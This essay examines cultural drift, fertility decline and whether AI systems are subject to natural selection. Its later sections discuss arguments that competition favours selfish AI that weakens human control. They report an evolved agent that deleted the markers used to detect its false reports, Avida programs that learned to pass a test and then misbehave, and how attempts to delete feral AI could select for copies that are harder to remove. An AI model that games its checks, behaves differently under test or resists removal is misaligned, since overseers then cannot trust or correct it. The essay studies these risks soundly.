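People already disagree about whether some current machines are conscious. The AI company Anthropic treats the question as open. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was unsure whether Claude was a "moral patient", a being whose interests matter morally (quoted in Suleyman, 2026, *A warning about 'model welfare'*). In February it interviewed an older model, Claude Opus 3, on its retirement, then gave it a blog because the model had said it would like to keep sharing its reflections. Since 12 November, Anthropic's usage policy has prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. *Is AI conscious?* (Elgan, 2026) ridicules the policy, but reports that the rule is meant only for extreme cases and does not cover ordinary frustration or dark fiction.

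Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, is certain that AIs are not conscious and wants them to stay that way. He argues that consciousness probably evolved to help living things stay alive, and that language models have no body to regulate. He also objects that Anthropic's evidence is circular, since Claude expresses uncertainty about its moral status after Anthropic trains it on a document that describes that status as uncertain.

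His greatest fear is loss of control, because he thinks an AI that believed it had rights might be impossible to contain. In November, Twin Cities News Talk's *Microsoft AI CEO Warns Against Conscious AI Development* (2026) reported his warning that conscious AI could compete with people for resources. In December, he still called Anthropic's approach a dangerous mistake, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026).

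Suleyman's point about circularity is sound, but it applies equally to denials. In August 2025 he called for AI that works as well as possible while "minimizing markers of consciousness" (quoted in Willison, 2025). If developers trained a model never to claim feelings, it would deny having them whether or not it did.

Suleyman's biological argument does not depend on models' output, but it is less settled than he suggests. It conflicts with Chalmers's principle and with any theory on which the right organisation is enough for consciousness. Mogensen quotes a 2023 expert report which found that people could realistically build conscious AI in the near term if the right causal organisation is all that consciousness requires. If Suleyman is right that consciousness needs a living body, uploads would not be conscious either, and Bostrom's uninhabited society could arise without outsourcing if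 people uploaded or left the world to machines.

AI systems also make one of the scenario's premises easier to satisfy. An upload begins with a human mind and would have to lose its consciousness, but an AI built from scratch may never have any. If today's models have no experiences, consciousness could become rarer without any mind losing it, because unconscious machines took over more of the world's work and resources. That need not be a disaster while there are conscious people to benefit, but it would become one if the machines eventually displaced them.

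If today's models do have experiences, later versions could lose them without anyone noticing. Developers select models for how well they work and what they output, and both could stay the same or improve while the experience disappeared. Brain research offers no ready-made test for this. Ferrante and colleagues could look for signs of consciousness in the cortex because they were confident that their volunteers had seen the pictures. We would not have that confidence about a redesigned mind, because we would be trying to find out whether it sees anything.

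## Cultural change that selection does not correct

Both of Bostrom's scenarios involve intense competition, but Hanson, writing about cultural drift, worries that human cultures compete too little. Norms about marriage, work, education and children have changed a great deal in the past century, and he argues that hardly anything now removes the changes that weaken the societies adopting them.

Hanson considers culture the main reason humans have outdone other animals. People copy useful behaviour, so improvements accumulate much faster than genes can change. But they also copy harmful behaviour. Hanson thinks that for most of history, societies with harmful norms shrank or collapsed, and more successful neighbours replaced them. In *Our Big Oops*, an essay on his blog, he argues that this process no longer works for the norms that a whole society shares.

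### Four quantities

Hanson compares cultural evolution to driving, where staying on the road depends on the car's speed, the bends in the road and how well the driver steers. He argues that whether cultures stay adapted to their surroundings depends on four quantities, and that all four have become less favorable over the past three centuries.

| Quantity | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of cultures | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | One or two hundred national cultures, under a single world elite culture |
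| Strength of selection | Famine, war and disease often ended a culture | Cultures rarely die, and differences in fertility take centuries to matter |
| Speed of environmental change | Population doubled about every 1,000 years | The world economy doubles in under 20 years |
| Rate of internal change | Communities tried to keep their customs | Activists and youth movements set out to change them |

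Hanson explained these changes in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interview with Ivan, who writes the blog Nothing Human. In 1700 most people lived in largely self-sufficient communities of about a thousand. Governments later merged these into nations with a common language and market, and over the past century the elites of different nations have become more alike. People still differ in their food, clothes, holidays and favourite films, but Hanson thinks these differences hardly affect which groups last. He thinks differences in how people marry and how many children they have matter much more, and that those have narrowed.

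A village close to starvation might not survive a harmful marriage custom, whereas a rich country at peace can keep one for generations. Meanwhile, reformers have been producing new norms faster. Hanson dates this to around 1900, when modernist artists and intellectuals began to seek change deliberately and high schools brought teenagers together in large numbers. He doesn't think reformers choose their causes at random, but he argues that their reasons have little to do with whether a society will last.

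Hanson gives no formula, but biologists have a standard model of a population following a moving optimum, which shows how the four quantities combine. Suppose the most adaptive value of some norm moves at speed $k$, while internal changes push actual norms the other way at speed $d$. Selection pulls the average norm back towards the optimum at a rate of $s \times V \times L$, where $s$ is the strength of selection, $V$ is the variance among cultures and $L$ is the average norm's distance from the optimum. The distance stops growing once the pull equals the push:

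$$L = \frac{k + d}{sV}$$

If $k$ and $d$ both become 50 times as large, cultures end up 50 times as far from the optimum. If selection also becomes half as strong, they end up 100 times as far away. If all cultures become alike, $V$ is zero and selection can't move them back toward the optimum, because there are no differences between them for it to act on.

Hanson's historical figures are rough. World population roughly doubled between 1500 and 1800, so by 1700 conditions were already changing faster than a thousand-year doubling time suggests. Neighbouring villages were also not culturally independent. The Catholic Church, for example, set the rules of marriage for much of Europe, so there were far fewer separate marriage cultures than villages.

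Some variety has also survived. Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, find that societies descended from more diverse prehistoric populations remain more culturally diverse, despite pressure to converge. Their evidence includes folklore and music, which Hanson would discount, but also norms and values. When Ivan pointed out that religious and conservative people still have more children, Hanson replied that even ten distinct ways of life would be very few compared with hundreds of thousands.

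### Why technology keeps improving

Hanson thinks cultural evolution still works in some areas. He accepts that technology and business methods are improving at record rates, because one person or company can try something new without anyone else's permission. Rivals copy a new kind of battery if it works, and only its maker loses money if it fails.

Other practices can't vary so easily. Hanson's example is payment for human organs, which only Iran allows. A doctor elsewhere who thinks payment would save lives can't try it, and practice will change only if other governments find Iran's experience persuasive. Moral and legal norms are often hard to vary in this way, because people feel strongly that their neighbours should follow the same norms. There are fewer independent trials when larger groups must change together.

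Hanson supports this with an analogy from biology. Members of a species must share certain features in order to breed, so those features evolve mainly through some species leaving more descendant species than others. According to Hanson, more of today's life descends from species in fragmented habitats, such as reefs and rainforests, than from species in large uniform ones. He also says that industries with many small firms innovate more overall, even though ideas spread more easily inside a large firm. He concludes that competition between company cultures matters more than improvement within them.

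The analogy is loose, however. A company can copy a rival's culture or hire its managers, but a reef fish can't adopt another species' body plan. Cultures are more like companies in this respect. If a government can see that another country's schools work better and copy them, it can correct a mistake without any culture dying out.

### Drift that need not be random

Hanson uses "drift" for any change that selection doesn't correct, not just random drift, which should hardly affect a culture shared by billions of people. He has compared it to a leaf drifting in a stream, which moves without steering but mostly goes in one direction.

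Some cultures may simply drift aimlessly away from customs that used to work. Hanson also expects a more predictable kind of drift, in which people return to inclinations that culture once restrained. He suggests that farming societies survived by teaching self-control, hard work and obedience to people whose ancestors had been foragers. Now that the pressure has eased, people may be returning to forager habits, with more leisure, travel, democracy and promiscuity, and less war, religion and fertility.

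In the Price equation, random drift and selection both act through the covariance term. Much of the cultural change Hanson describes belongs in the transmission term instead, and too few cultures fail for selection to reverse it.

### Falling fertility as evidence

Hanson also blames cultural drift for mental illness, drug addiction, overregulation and excessive spending on medicine and education. These are hard to use as evidence because people disagree about how much has gone wrong and what caused it. Fertility is easier to measure and more directly tied to biological fitness. Hanson argues that a healthy species does not start to shrink in times of peace and plenty, yet humanity seems about to do so. He was struck that several separate cultural trends, such as longer education and more intensive careers, all push fertility down.

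A population replaces itself in the long run if women have about 2.1 children each on average, or slightly more where many people die young. According to Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries* (2026), the UN counts 131 of 237 countries and areas where the average is below 2.1, and about 68 per cent of the world's population lives in those 131. In South Korea, Singapore and China, women have around one child each on average, or fewer.

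Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conclude in *Terra Incognita* (2026) that humanity is "likely below replacement fertility" for the first time in history, as quoted in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026). They put global fertility at about 2.2 or less and expect population to peak at 9 billion in 2056, according to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究* (2026). The UN also expects population to decline, but from a later and higher peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s, as Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) reports.

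Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also found that fertility was still trending downwards in 219 countries and territories, and that none showed a clear sign of lasting stability. Fertility is falling in rich and poor countries and across different religions, which we would expect if a single world culture were spreading, as Hanson believes.

Economists who study the causes of falling fertility partly agree with him. Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, conclude that the decline in rich countries probably reflects changing norms about work, parenting, gender roles and leisure, which have made parenthood less central to adult life. But a lack of selection may not be why those norms changed. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, attributes the trend to modernity, which makes childlessness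 cheap and a third child more expensive. Even quite separate cultures might respond to those changes in the same way.

French history also complicates Hanson's account. French fertility began to fall in the eighteenth century, about a century before the government merged the peasants' local cultures into a national one. A loss of cultural variety therefore can't have started the decline, though it may have helped low fertility spread later.

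### Decline and replacement

Hanson expects that if current trends continue, world population will peak and fall, and the economy will then shrink too. Innovation would then slow to a halt, and liberal institutions would weaken because societies would no longer need openness to keep up with innovative rivals. Eventually, small, insular religious groups with large families would replace the present civilisation. His examples are the Amish in North America and the Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, whose numbers he says double about every 20 years. He compares them to the early Christians, whose numbers grew at a similar rate for three centuries and who took over the Roman Empire.

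Hanson puts the Amish at about 400,000. If they kept doubling every 20 years, there would be about 410 million of them in 200 years, or about 5 per cent of today's world population. They would catch up with everyone else sooner if the rest of humanity were shrinking. If the other 8 billion people declined by 1 per cent a year, roughly what a fertility rate of 1.55 would eventually produce, the two populations would be equal after about 220 years, at some 860 million each. If the Amish instead doubled every 40 years, it would take about 360 years.

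The growth of these sects may well slow. In *Robert Boyd & Peter Richerson*, an interview with the podcaster Joseph Walker, the ecologist Peter Richerson says that the Hutterites, Bostrom's example of a fast-growing sect, have had to reduce their families from about seven children to five or six. They were multiplying too quickly to pay for new colonies, because modern farms need expensive land and machinery. He adds that Mormon fertility has already fallen most of the way to the average. But many Amish have moved from farming to factory work and remained separate by working for employers who hire only Amish.

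Richerson once estimated that in about 200 years half of North Americans would be Anabaptists, the group of sects that includes the Amish and Hutterites. But he says the data on them are poor. Robert Boyd, an anthropologist who developed much of the theory of cultural evolution with him, points out that a hostile majority might suppress such a group before it became dominant. The Roman comparison is also not very close, because Christianity grew largely by converting adults, whereas few outsiders become Amish.

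Hanson's prediction about innovation rests on economic growth models, especially one by Charles Jones, in which people produce ideas and a shrinking population eventually produces almost none. If population fell by 1 per cent a year for ever, all future labour would add up to only what a population of today's size provides in a century, whereas the total for a stable population would keep growing. Jones, however, said his results were "not a forecast".

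Boyd thinks universities and research institutions have made progress much less dependent on population size. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Ivan doubts that population is the right thing to track, since innovation has always been very unevenly spread across history. Britain was exceptionally innovative before the Industrial Revolution, although its population was not especially large.

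AI challenges the forecast more directly. Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI could replace the missing workers and keep the economy growing, but he doubted it would arrive in the 50 to 100 years he thought were left. His doubt now looks too pessimistic, and he has become somewhat more hopeful. But AI could prevent the economic decline without ending cultural drift, because machines that supply inventions would not correct anyone's norms.

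### Copying prestigious people

Boyd and Richerson offer a different explanation for low fertility. In a traditional farming village, the most admired man might be the best farmer, who could support a large family. Once a village modernises, people admire teachers, policemen and others with salaries. These jobs require years of education, so the people who get them tend to marry late and have few children. Others copy their way of life and so have small families too.

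Suppose half the families in a village have four children and half have two. Two thirds of the next generation then grow up in large families, and if children simply copied their parents, the share holding the small-family norm would fall from 50 to 33 per cent. But if more than a quarter of all the children instead copy a prestigious outsider with a small family, the small-family norm spreads, even though its carriers have half as many children.

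In this account, selection on culture is strong, but it favours ideas that attract imitators, and those ideas reduce the number of descendants people have. Boyd compares this to sexual selection producing ornaments that harm the animals carrying them. He and Richerson see no law that makes cultural and genetic success go together. Richerson says that fertility-reducing culture "might persist to extinction of humans", though he thinks the growth of the Anabaptists is already correcting it. Anabaptist groups keep their own standards of prestige and live among relatives, who are more likely than colleagues to encourage someone to have children.

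Hanson replies that this describes cultural drift. People have always copied whoever has prestige, but societies that admired the wrong people used to lose out to their neighbours. Now a society can adopt bad standards of prestige and keep them.

The two explanations are compatible, because one concerns the spread of norms within a society and the other concerns competition between societies. But they have different implications for whether more competition would help. When Walker suggested that weak competition between groups might explain why fertility hasn't recovered, Boyd asked, "Why would cultural group selection favour larger families?" A small, rich country with advanced weapons may defeat a larger, poorer one or attract its people. If so, reviving competition between cultures could preserve low fertility for a long time.

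### Maladaptive for whom?

A norm can be maladaptive and still be good. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a forum post about a 2024 talk by Hanson, asks from whose point of view cultural drift is a problem. If the Amish replace liberal societies by having more children, selection is working as it should. Hanson urges his audience to look at culture from outside, but the losses he lists, such as innovation and liberal values, matter to people inside a liberal culture. The critic would prefer him to say simply that liberal societies are shrinking, illiberal ones are growing, and this is bad.

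Hanson answered in the comments that he does mean to protect things people value about their culture, and that he uses the outside view to show them the threat. Elsewhere he argues that anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to exist. This gives people a reason to care about adaptation as a means, but not a reason to adopt whatever norms spread best. A society that survived by giving up open inquiry would have lost what Hanson says he values most.

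Ivan is less alarmed than Hanson by the prospect of replacement. The Amish way of life seems tolerable to him, and by some counts about 10 per cent of Americans descend from the *Mayflower* Puritans, who were also an insular, fertile group. He also doubts that truth-seeking would disappear, since it is useful, and suggests that institutions like monasteries could preserve it through a dark age.

Hanson said in the 2024 talk that the outcome was "not existential". He expects several centuries of decline, after which the new dominant groups would grow rich, form another world culture and start drifting too. One such cycle would not be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, since civilisation could recover, but an endless series might be, because humanity would survive without ever getting far beyond its present condition. That is close to what Bostrom called a crunch.

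Societies can also correct mistakes without selection. Galor and colleagues' theory treats parents adapting what they teach their children as a separate force from copying between groups and selection. Governments can notice falling birth rates and respond. In the equation for the distance from the optimum, successful reform would make $d$ negative, meaning that deliberate change would help norms keep up. Hanson's argument therefore requires such efforts to fail too. Their record on fertility so far makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

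### The lost tools of Tasmania

A culture can also lose things that its members want to keep. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia thousands of years ago. Walker says that by the time Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait had hundreds. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish remains at older Tasmanian sites, but both disappeared from the record a few thousand years ago.

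The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed an explanation in 2004, in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. Most learners fall short, but a few do better by luck or insight, and the next generation copies the best of them. Henrich used the Price equation to work out the change in average skill:

$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N)$$

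Here $\alpha$ measures how far a typical learner falls short of the expert, $\beta$ measures how much learners vary, $N$ is the number of people who learn from the same pool, and 0.577 is a mathematical constant. A larger population is more likely to contain an exceptional learner, so average skill rises if $N$ is above a threshold and falls if $N$ is below it.

The population needed to maintain a skill depends on how hard the skill is to learn. If $\alpha$ is 8 times $\beta$, it takes about 1,700 people. If $\alpha$ is 10 times $\beta$, it takes about 12,400. A population of 4,000, a common estimate for Tasmania at European contact, would therefore keep the first skill and gradually lose the second, even though everyone wanted both and copied the best expert available.

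Critics dispute both the model and the history. The archaeologist Harry Allen had argued in 1979 that Tasmanians gave up fish for foods richer in fat as the climate cooled, which would have been a sensible choice. The anthropologist Dwight Read later argued that the environment explains the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools better than population size does. In 2016 Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues added that people in such societies often learn from their parents rather than from the most skilled person in the whole population, and that evidence from other places gives the theory little consistent support. Because Tasmania is a single case, the effects of its isolation, climate and population size are hard to separate.

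Even if Henrich is right about Tasmania, the model gives little reason to fear a general collapse of technology. Skill in the model depends on the logarithm of population, so halving a pool of 8 billion learners would lower the positive term by only about 3 per cent. Boyd, who found more complex fishing tools on larger and better-connected Pacific islands, says he would worry about a world population of 100,000 but not one of billions. Skills that only a few hundred specialists share would be at greater risk.

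The model also assumes that learners can recognise the best expert. This is reasonable for making fish-hooks, because learners can soon see whether a hook catches fish. It is much less reasonable for bringing up children or running a legal system, where the results may take decades to appear. Norms could therefore deteriorate even in a very large population that preserved its technology easily.

### When machines carry culture

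Until recently, a song, belief or custom could survive only if people remembered it and passed it on. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that this has kept culture roughly compatible with human interests. A culture that killed or disabled everyone who adopted it would soon have had nobody left to pass it on. This limited how harmful a culture could be, but many societies have still practised slavery or sent their young men to pointless wars.

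AI systems can now write stories, recommend them, discuss them and learn from them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that as AI systems take over more of this work, culture will depend less on human participation and change faster than people can judge the results. Ideas could then spread because they suit machines, or the companies running them, even if they harm people. Kulveit and colleagues also think that losing influence over culture would make it harder for people to keep influence over the economy and the state.

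Suppose a harmful belief gains only half as many new human carriers as a rival belief, but AI systems reproduce it 20 per cent more often than the rival. The belief declines until AI systems do more than about 71 per cent of the copying. It then spreads, even if its content stays the same and no AI system intends harm.

Experiments show that language models can form conventions without people. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had groups of 24 to 200 AI agents play a game in which pairs tried to choose the same name for something. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, yet whole groups settled on one name. The groups often favoured particular names even when individual agents had shown no preference, so testing each agent separately would not have revealed which name the group would adopt. A small minority that kept using a different name could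 also change the convention.

Other experiments suggest that repeated copying by AI reduces variety. Arend Hintze and colleagues (2025) linked an image generator to a model that described images, so that each description became the prompt for the next picture. In 700 runs with very different starting prompts, the pictures converged on about a dozen stock themes, such as lighthouses in storms and grand interiors. Jérémy Perez and colleagues (2025) passed texts along chains of language models and found that the texts moved towards typical levels of properties such as positivity and length. This effect was stronger when the instructions were open-ended than when a model only had to rephrase the text.

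AI suggestions can also make people's own writing more alike. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as food and festivals, some with AI suggestions. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans', including in how they described their own customs.

These experiments measured short-term changes in names, pictures and prose, not in the norms that Hanson thinks matter for survival. Closed loops of models also differ from the real world, where people keep adding new material. But the experiments do show that copying can remove variety even when nothing is competing for resources. If billions of people come to rely on a few similar models for advice about work, marriage and children, the same effect could reduce the variety that selection between cultures requires.

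### Too much selection and too little

In the scenarios Bostrom fears, strong selection removes leisure because it gives no competitive advantage. Hanson worries instead about weak selection. He thinks weak competition is one reason people have so much leisure now, and he lists the growth of leisure among the possible signs of drift. The weak selection that worries Hanson therefore protects many of the things Bostrom wants to save.

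Bostrom and Hanson fear different kinds of loss. Suppose a society could grow by 2 per cent a year if it did only what helped it grow, but activities that people value for their own sake reduce this to 0.5 per cent. It can survive indefinitely on its own. Bostrom's problem arises if a rival gives up those activities and grows at the full 2 per cent. The society's size relative to the rival's then halves about every 46 years, although it is still growing. In Hanson's problem, the society's norms drift until they lower its growth from the possible 2 per cent to minus 1 per cent, so it shrinks even without a rival.

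Both problems can affect the same society at once, because selection may be strong on some traits and weak on others. Companies compete intensely on prices and products, and those that fall behind soon fail. The shared rules that limit what companies may do are under no comparable pressure, so they could drift towards, for example, allowing companies to replace conscious workers with unconscious ones. Market competition, no longer restrained by those rules, could then spread the practice quickly.

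Cultural drift could also be followed by the kind of selection Bostrom describes. Hanson expects human-level AI to drive wages down to subsistence, and thinks this could strengthen cultural selection if AIs were free to develop cultures separate from human ones. Many independent AI cultures, all close to subsistence and able to fail, would restore the variety and selection that he thinks humanity has lost. They would also meet most of the conditions under which Bostrom expects play and consciousness to disappear.

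## Are AI systems already subject to natural selection?

AI systems meet the basic conditions for natural selection because they differ from one another, new ones resemble old ones, and some spread much more than others. Researchers disagree about whether AI is evolving like wild animals, which compete for food and territory, or like dogs and wheat, whose breeders decide which ones reproduce.

### What gets copied, and who chooses

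A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training. Thousands of identical copies may answer users at the same time. Copying introduces almost no errors, so nearly all variation comes from deliberate changes. Developers train a model further on new material (fine-tuning), combine the weights of several models (merging), or rewrite the instructions and tools that turn a model into an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out that every new model adds to the variation that selection can act on.

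A fine-tuned model keeps most of its parent's abilities. A model trained from scratch inherits less directly, through its design, its training methods and any text by earlier models in its training data. Models can also inherit traits that nobody meant to pass on. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on those numbers alone. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. The preference did not carry over between models with different starting weights.

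Several groups select among AI systems. Developers keep the versions that score well in tests, customers choose between products, and hobbyists decide which freely available models to download and modify.

### Why competition might favour selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, claims that natural selection may become the dominant force in AI development, whatever individual developers intend, and that it tends to favour selfish behaviour.

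He expects competition between companies, and between armies, to weaken human control gradually. People will check an AI's work carefully at first. After months without finding a mistake, they will save money by no longer checking, and then give the AI vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Organisations that refuse to do this will lose to competitors that do. Once AIs design their successors, a generation might last minutes, and the intentions of the original programmers will matter less and less.

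To explain why selection would favor selfish AIs, Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus some profitable illegal things, so other companies may copy it. He also imagines two AIs that differ only in how easily their owners can switch them off. If a company relies on one so heavily in its daily work that removing it would be very disruptive, that AI will probably stay in use longer. This can happen without anyone planning it and without the AI wanting to survive.

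He cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems learned for themselves and became far more capable, but even their developers had trouble explaining what they did. Developers gave up transparency because the less transparent systems performed better.

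In this argument, "selfish" broadly describes any behaviour that helps an AI's information spread, often at others' expense, with or without intent. An AI that takes over someone's job has often behaved selfishly by this definition. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on the same argument, also counts AIs that help people build more intelligent systems that are harder to interpret, and stresses that none of this requires malice. The power loom would also count as selfish, since it spread by replacing weavers, even though it did not deceive its owners or resist removal. Finding selfishness in this broad sense therefore tells us little about whether AI will deceive people or cling to power.

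The economist Tyler Cowen has asked people who predict an AI catastrophe to put their arguments into formal models, as climate scientists do, so that others can examine the assumptions. Hendrycks cites the Price equation to show that selection can apply to AI, but he doesn't estimate its strength or direction. Whether selection favours lawbreaking, for example, depends on how well the law works. Suppose an agent gains 10 units by breaking a rule and loses 300 if it is caught. With a 2 per cent chance of being caught, it gains 4 units on average, but with a 5 per cent chance it loses 5. An agent that calculated perfectly would break the rule only in the first case, so on average it would never do worse than an honest one. But an agent that underestimated the risk would do worse, and customers might pay more for an agent they could trust.

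### Breeding docile machines

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets the minimal conditions for natural selection but argue that these conditions are too easy to meet to support Hendrycks's conclusion. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who describes evolving populations as more or less Darwinian depending on factors such as how faithfully members copy themselves, how gradually fitness changes with small changes in design, and how much a member's success depends on its own characteristics rather than luck. Animal species are typical Darwinian populations. Empires are marginal cases because they grow at different rates but don't clearly reproduce, and most computer viruses are marginal because they reproduce but hardly vary.

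AI development differs from typical Darwinian evolution in three ways. Unlike animals, which inherit almost everything from their parents, AI models can include methods that their developer borrowed from a competitor. Engineers can also replace a whole design, while evolution mostly proceeds by small variations. Most importantly, engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it. Selection still takes place, but blind variation followed by selection no longer explains most of the result.

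Estep (2026) adds in *Instrumental succession* that AI seems largely to lack other usual features of natural selection, including large populations of variants, reproduction and a life cycle that ends in death. Some of these may not be essential. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can evolve by natural selection even if its members never reproduce. Hendrycks likewise requires only that later systems resemble earlier ones, not that systems reproduce.

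Even strong selection need not produce selfish animals if a breeder controls it. Human Progress explains that people have usually killed dogs that attacked humans, or at least stopped them from breeding. Some breeds are aggressive towards other animals because their breeders wanted them to be. On this view, an animal is domesticated when people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since many of them roam freely and find their own mates.

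Boudry and Friederich think the market domesticates AI in much the same way. Customers, companies and regulators all want helpful, obedient systems, so developers copy those. A poodle isn't selfish, even though the genes for its coat could be called "selfish" because they spread by appealing to people. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could gravely endanger human societies if they "went feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision.

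This is a good reply to the inference from "AI evolves" to "AI will be selfish". It shows that the outcome depends on what breeders select for, but not that breeders will get the traits they want or stay in control.

### Breeders and ecosystems

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are less confident that breeders will stay in control. Their paper *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, defines evolvable AI as systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution", according to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from open competition and human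 control erodes.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw part of their evidence about ecosystems from Tierra, Tom Ray's world of self-copying programs, in which some programs evolved into parasites that ran their neighbours' copying code. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* recounts that the victims then evolved resistance, and new programs appeared that exploited the parasites. Groups of cooperating programs also evolved, and cheats invaded them. Ray hadn't rewarded any of this behaviour. The researchers conclude that selfishness is the default outcome when entities multiply, vary and compete in an ecosystem.

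They also argue that a system needn't be very intelligent to be dangerous. The rabies virus changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread, though it has no brain. Photosynthetic bacteria poisoned much of early life by releasing oxygen. So they focus less on when AI will match human intelligence than on when it will be able to evolve greater complexity without help.

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* objects to comparing AI development with domestication mainly because of the traits being selected. Breeding cows to give more milk does not make them better at escaping from farmers, but developers select AI for greater cognitive ability, which may help it deceive or evade the people in charge.

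Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming any harder to control. That is true, but a chess program can only choose moves, and getting better at chess teaches it nothing about computer security or its developers. An agent that writes software and uses the internet learns much that would be useful for evading control, even if nothing leads it to use that knowledge.

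Müller and his co-authors also object that nobody controls the copying of freely available models. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform might then select for engagement, and criminals for skill at breaking into computers. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, only with many breeders. Medieval farmers bred crops without central direction, and people bred very different dogs because they wanted different things from them. He thinks having many breeders makes it less likely that every AI will become selfish.

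The history of crops supports him only in part. Wild wheat and rice scatter their seeds when ripe, but domesticated varieties mostly hold on to them. Farmers in different places caused this change without planning it, by gathering and replanting the seeds that had stayed on the stalk. Independent breeders can converge on a trait that none of them chose, if their circumstances favor it. The crops became more dependent on people, but if millions of users keep whichever AI they would find hardest to give up, people could become more dependent on the AI.

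### What imperfect control selects for

If some AIs did go feral, attempts to remove them would select for copies that are harder to remove. Suppose that 1 copy in 10,000 has a feature that helps it avoid deletion, and that each clean-up removes 99 per cent of ordinary copies but only 50 per cent of those with the feature. The ratio of resistant to ordinary copies then rises fiftyfold each time. If both kinds multiply at the same rate between clean-ups, resistant copies outnumber ordinary ones by about 12 to 1 after three rounds. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in the same way. The three scientists conclude that control over AI reproduction must be complete.

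Boudry agrees that feral AI would be very hard to eradicate, but expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and the people who fight them, which has lasted for decades without catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. This comparison is reassuring only if feral AIs would need people to survive, as parasites need hosts. A competitor can take all the food and survive without its rivals. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear this kind of competition because AI systems and people use some of the same resources.

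Boudry recognises one exception to his rule: the several species of large animals that humans hunted to extinction in the late Pleistocene. He argues that those animals were slow-witted, while feral AIs would face domesticated AIs working for people. His optimism about feral AI therefore depends on the domesticated AIs staying loyal and at least roughly as capable as the feral ones.

### Agents bred by computer

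Developers already use evolutionary methods to improve AI. Promptbreeder varies the instructions given to language models and keeps those that work best. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does something similar with computer programs. One program it found sped up part of the training of the Gemini models that AlphaEvolve runs on.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, built in 2025 by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, evolves agents that write code. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite that agent's software, and tests the result on programming problems. Working versions join the archive and can become parents. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate on a set of real software bugs rose from 20 to 50 per cent. An agent that is better at coding is also better at rewriting agents, so the system partly improves its own source of variation.

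Müller and his co-authors consider such systems a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry disagrees because people chose the programming tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. He is right that this is breeding, but the experiment also showed how breeding can go wrong. In a separate run, the researchers tried to evolve agents that no longer falsely reported having used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring software used to detect false reports.

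### Judging by behaviour

This kind of failure became a central issue in July 2026, after PNAS published a commentary by Boudry. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argued that people will inevitably evaluate complex AI "phenotypically". A phenotype is the set of traits an organism displays, as distinct from its genes. Developers can see what a system does in a test but not why, and they may miss rare, catastrophic faults.

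Suppose a model fails dangerously once in 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of revealing no dangerous failures. If customers then give the model 10 million tasks a day, it will fail dangerously about 100 times a day.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this is probably true and carries some risk, but points out that the same was true of all breeding until recently. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics.

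Dog breeders, however, lived with their animals, so they could observe them in the situations that mattered, and a dog that behaved well for years was probably safe. A developer tests an AI under artificial conditions that the system may be able to distinguish from real use. Even very simple programs can evolve to do this. Around 2001 Charles Ofria, one of the creators of Avida, wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose sharply. The test always used the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. These programs passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main population.

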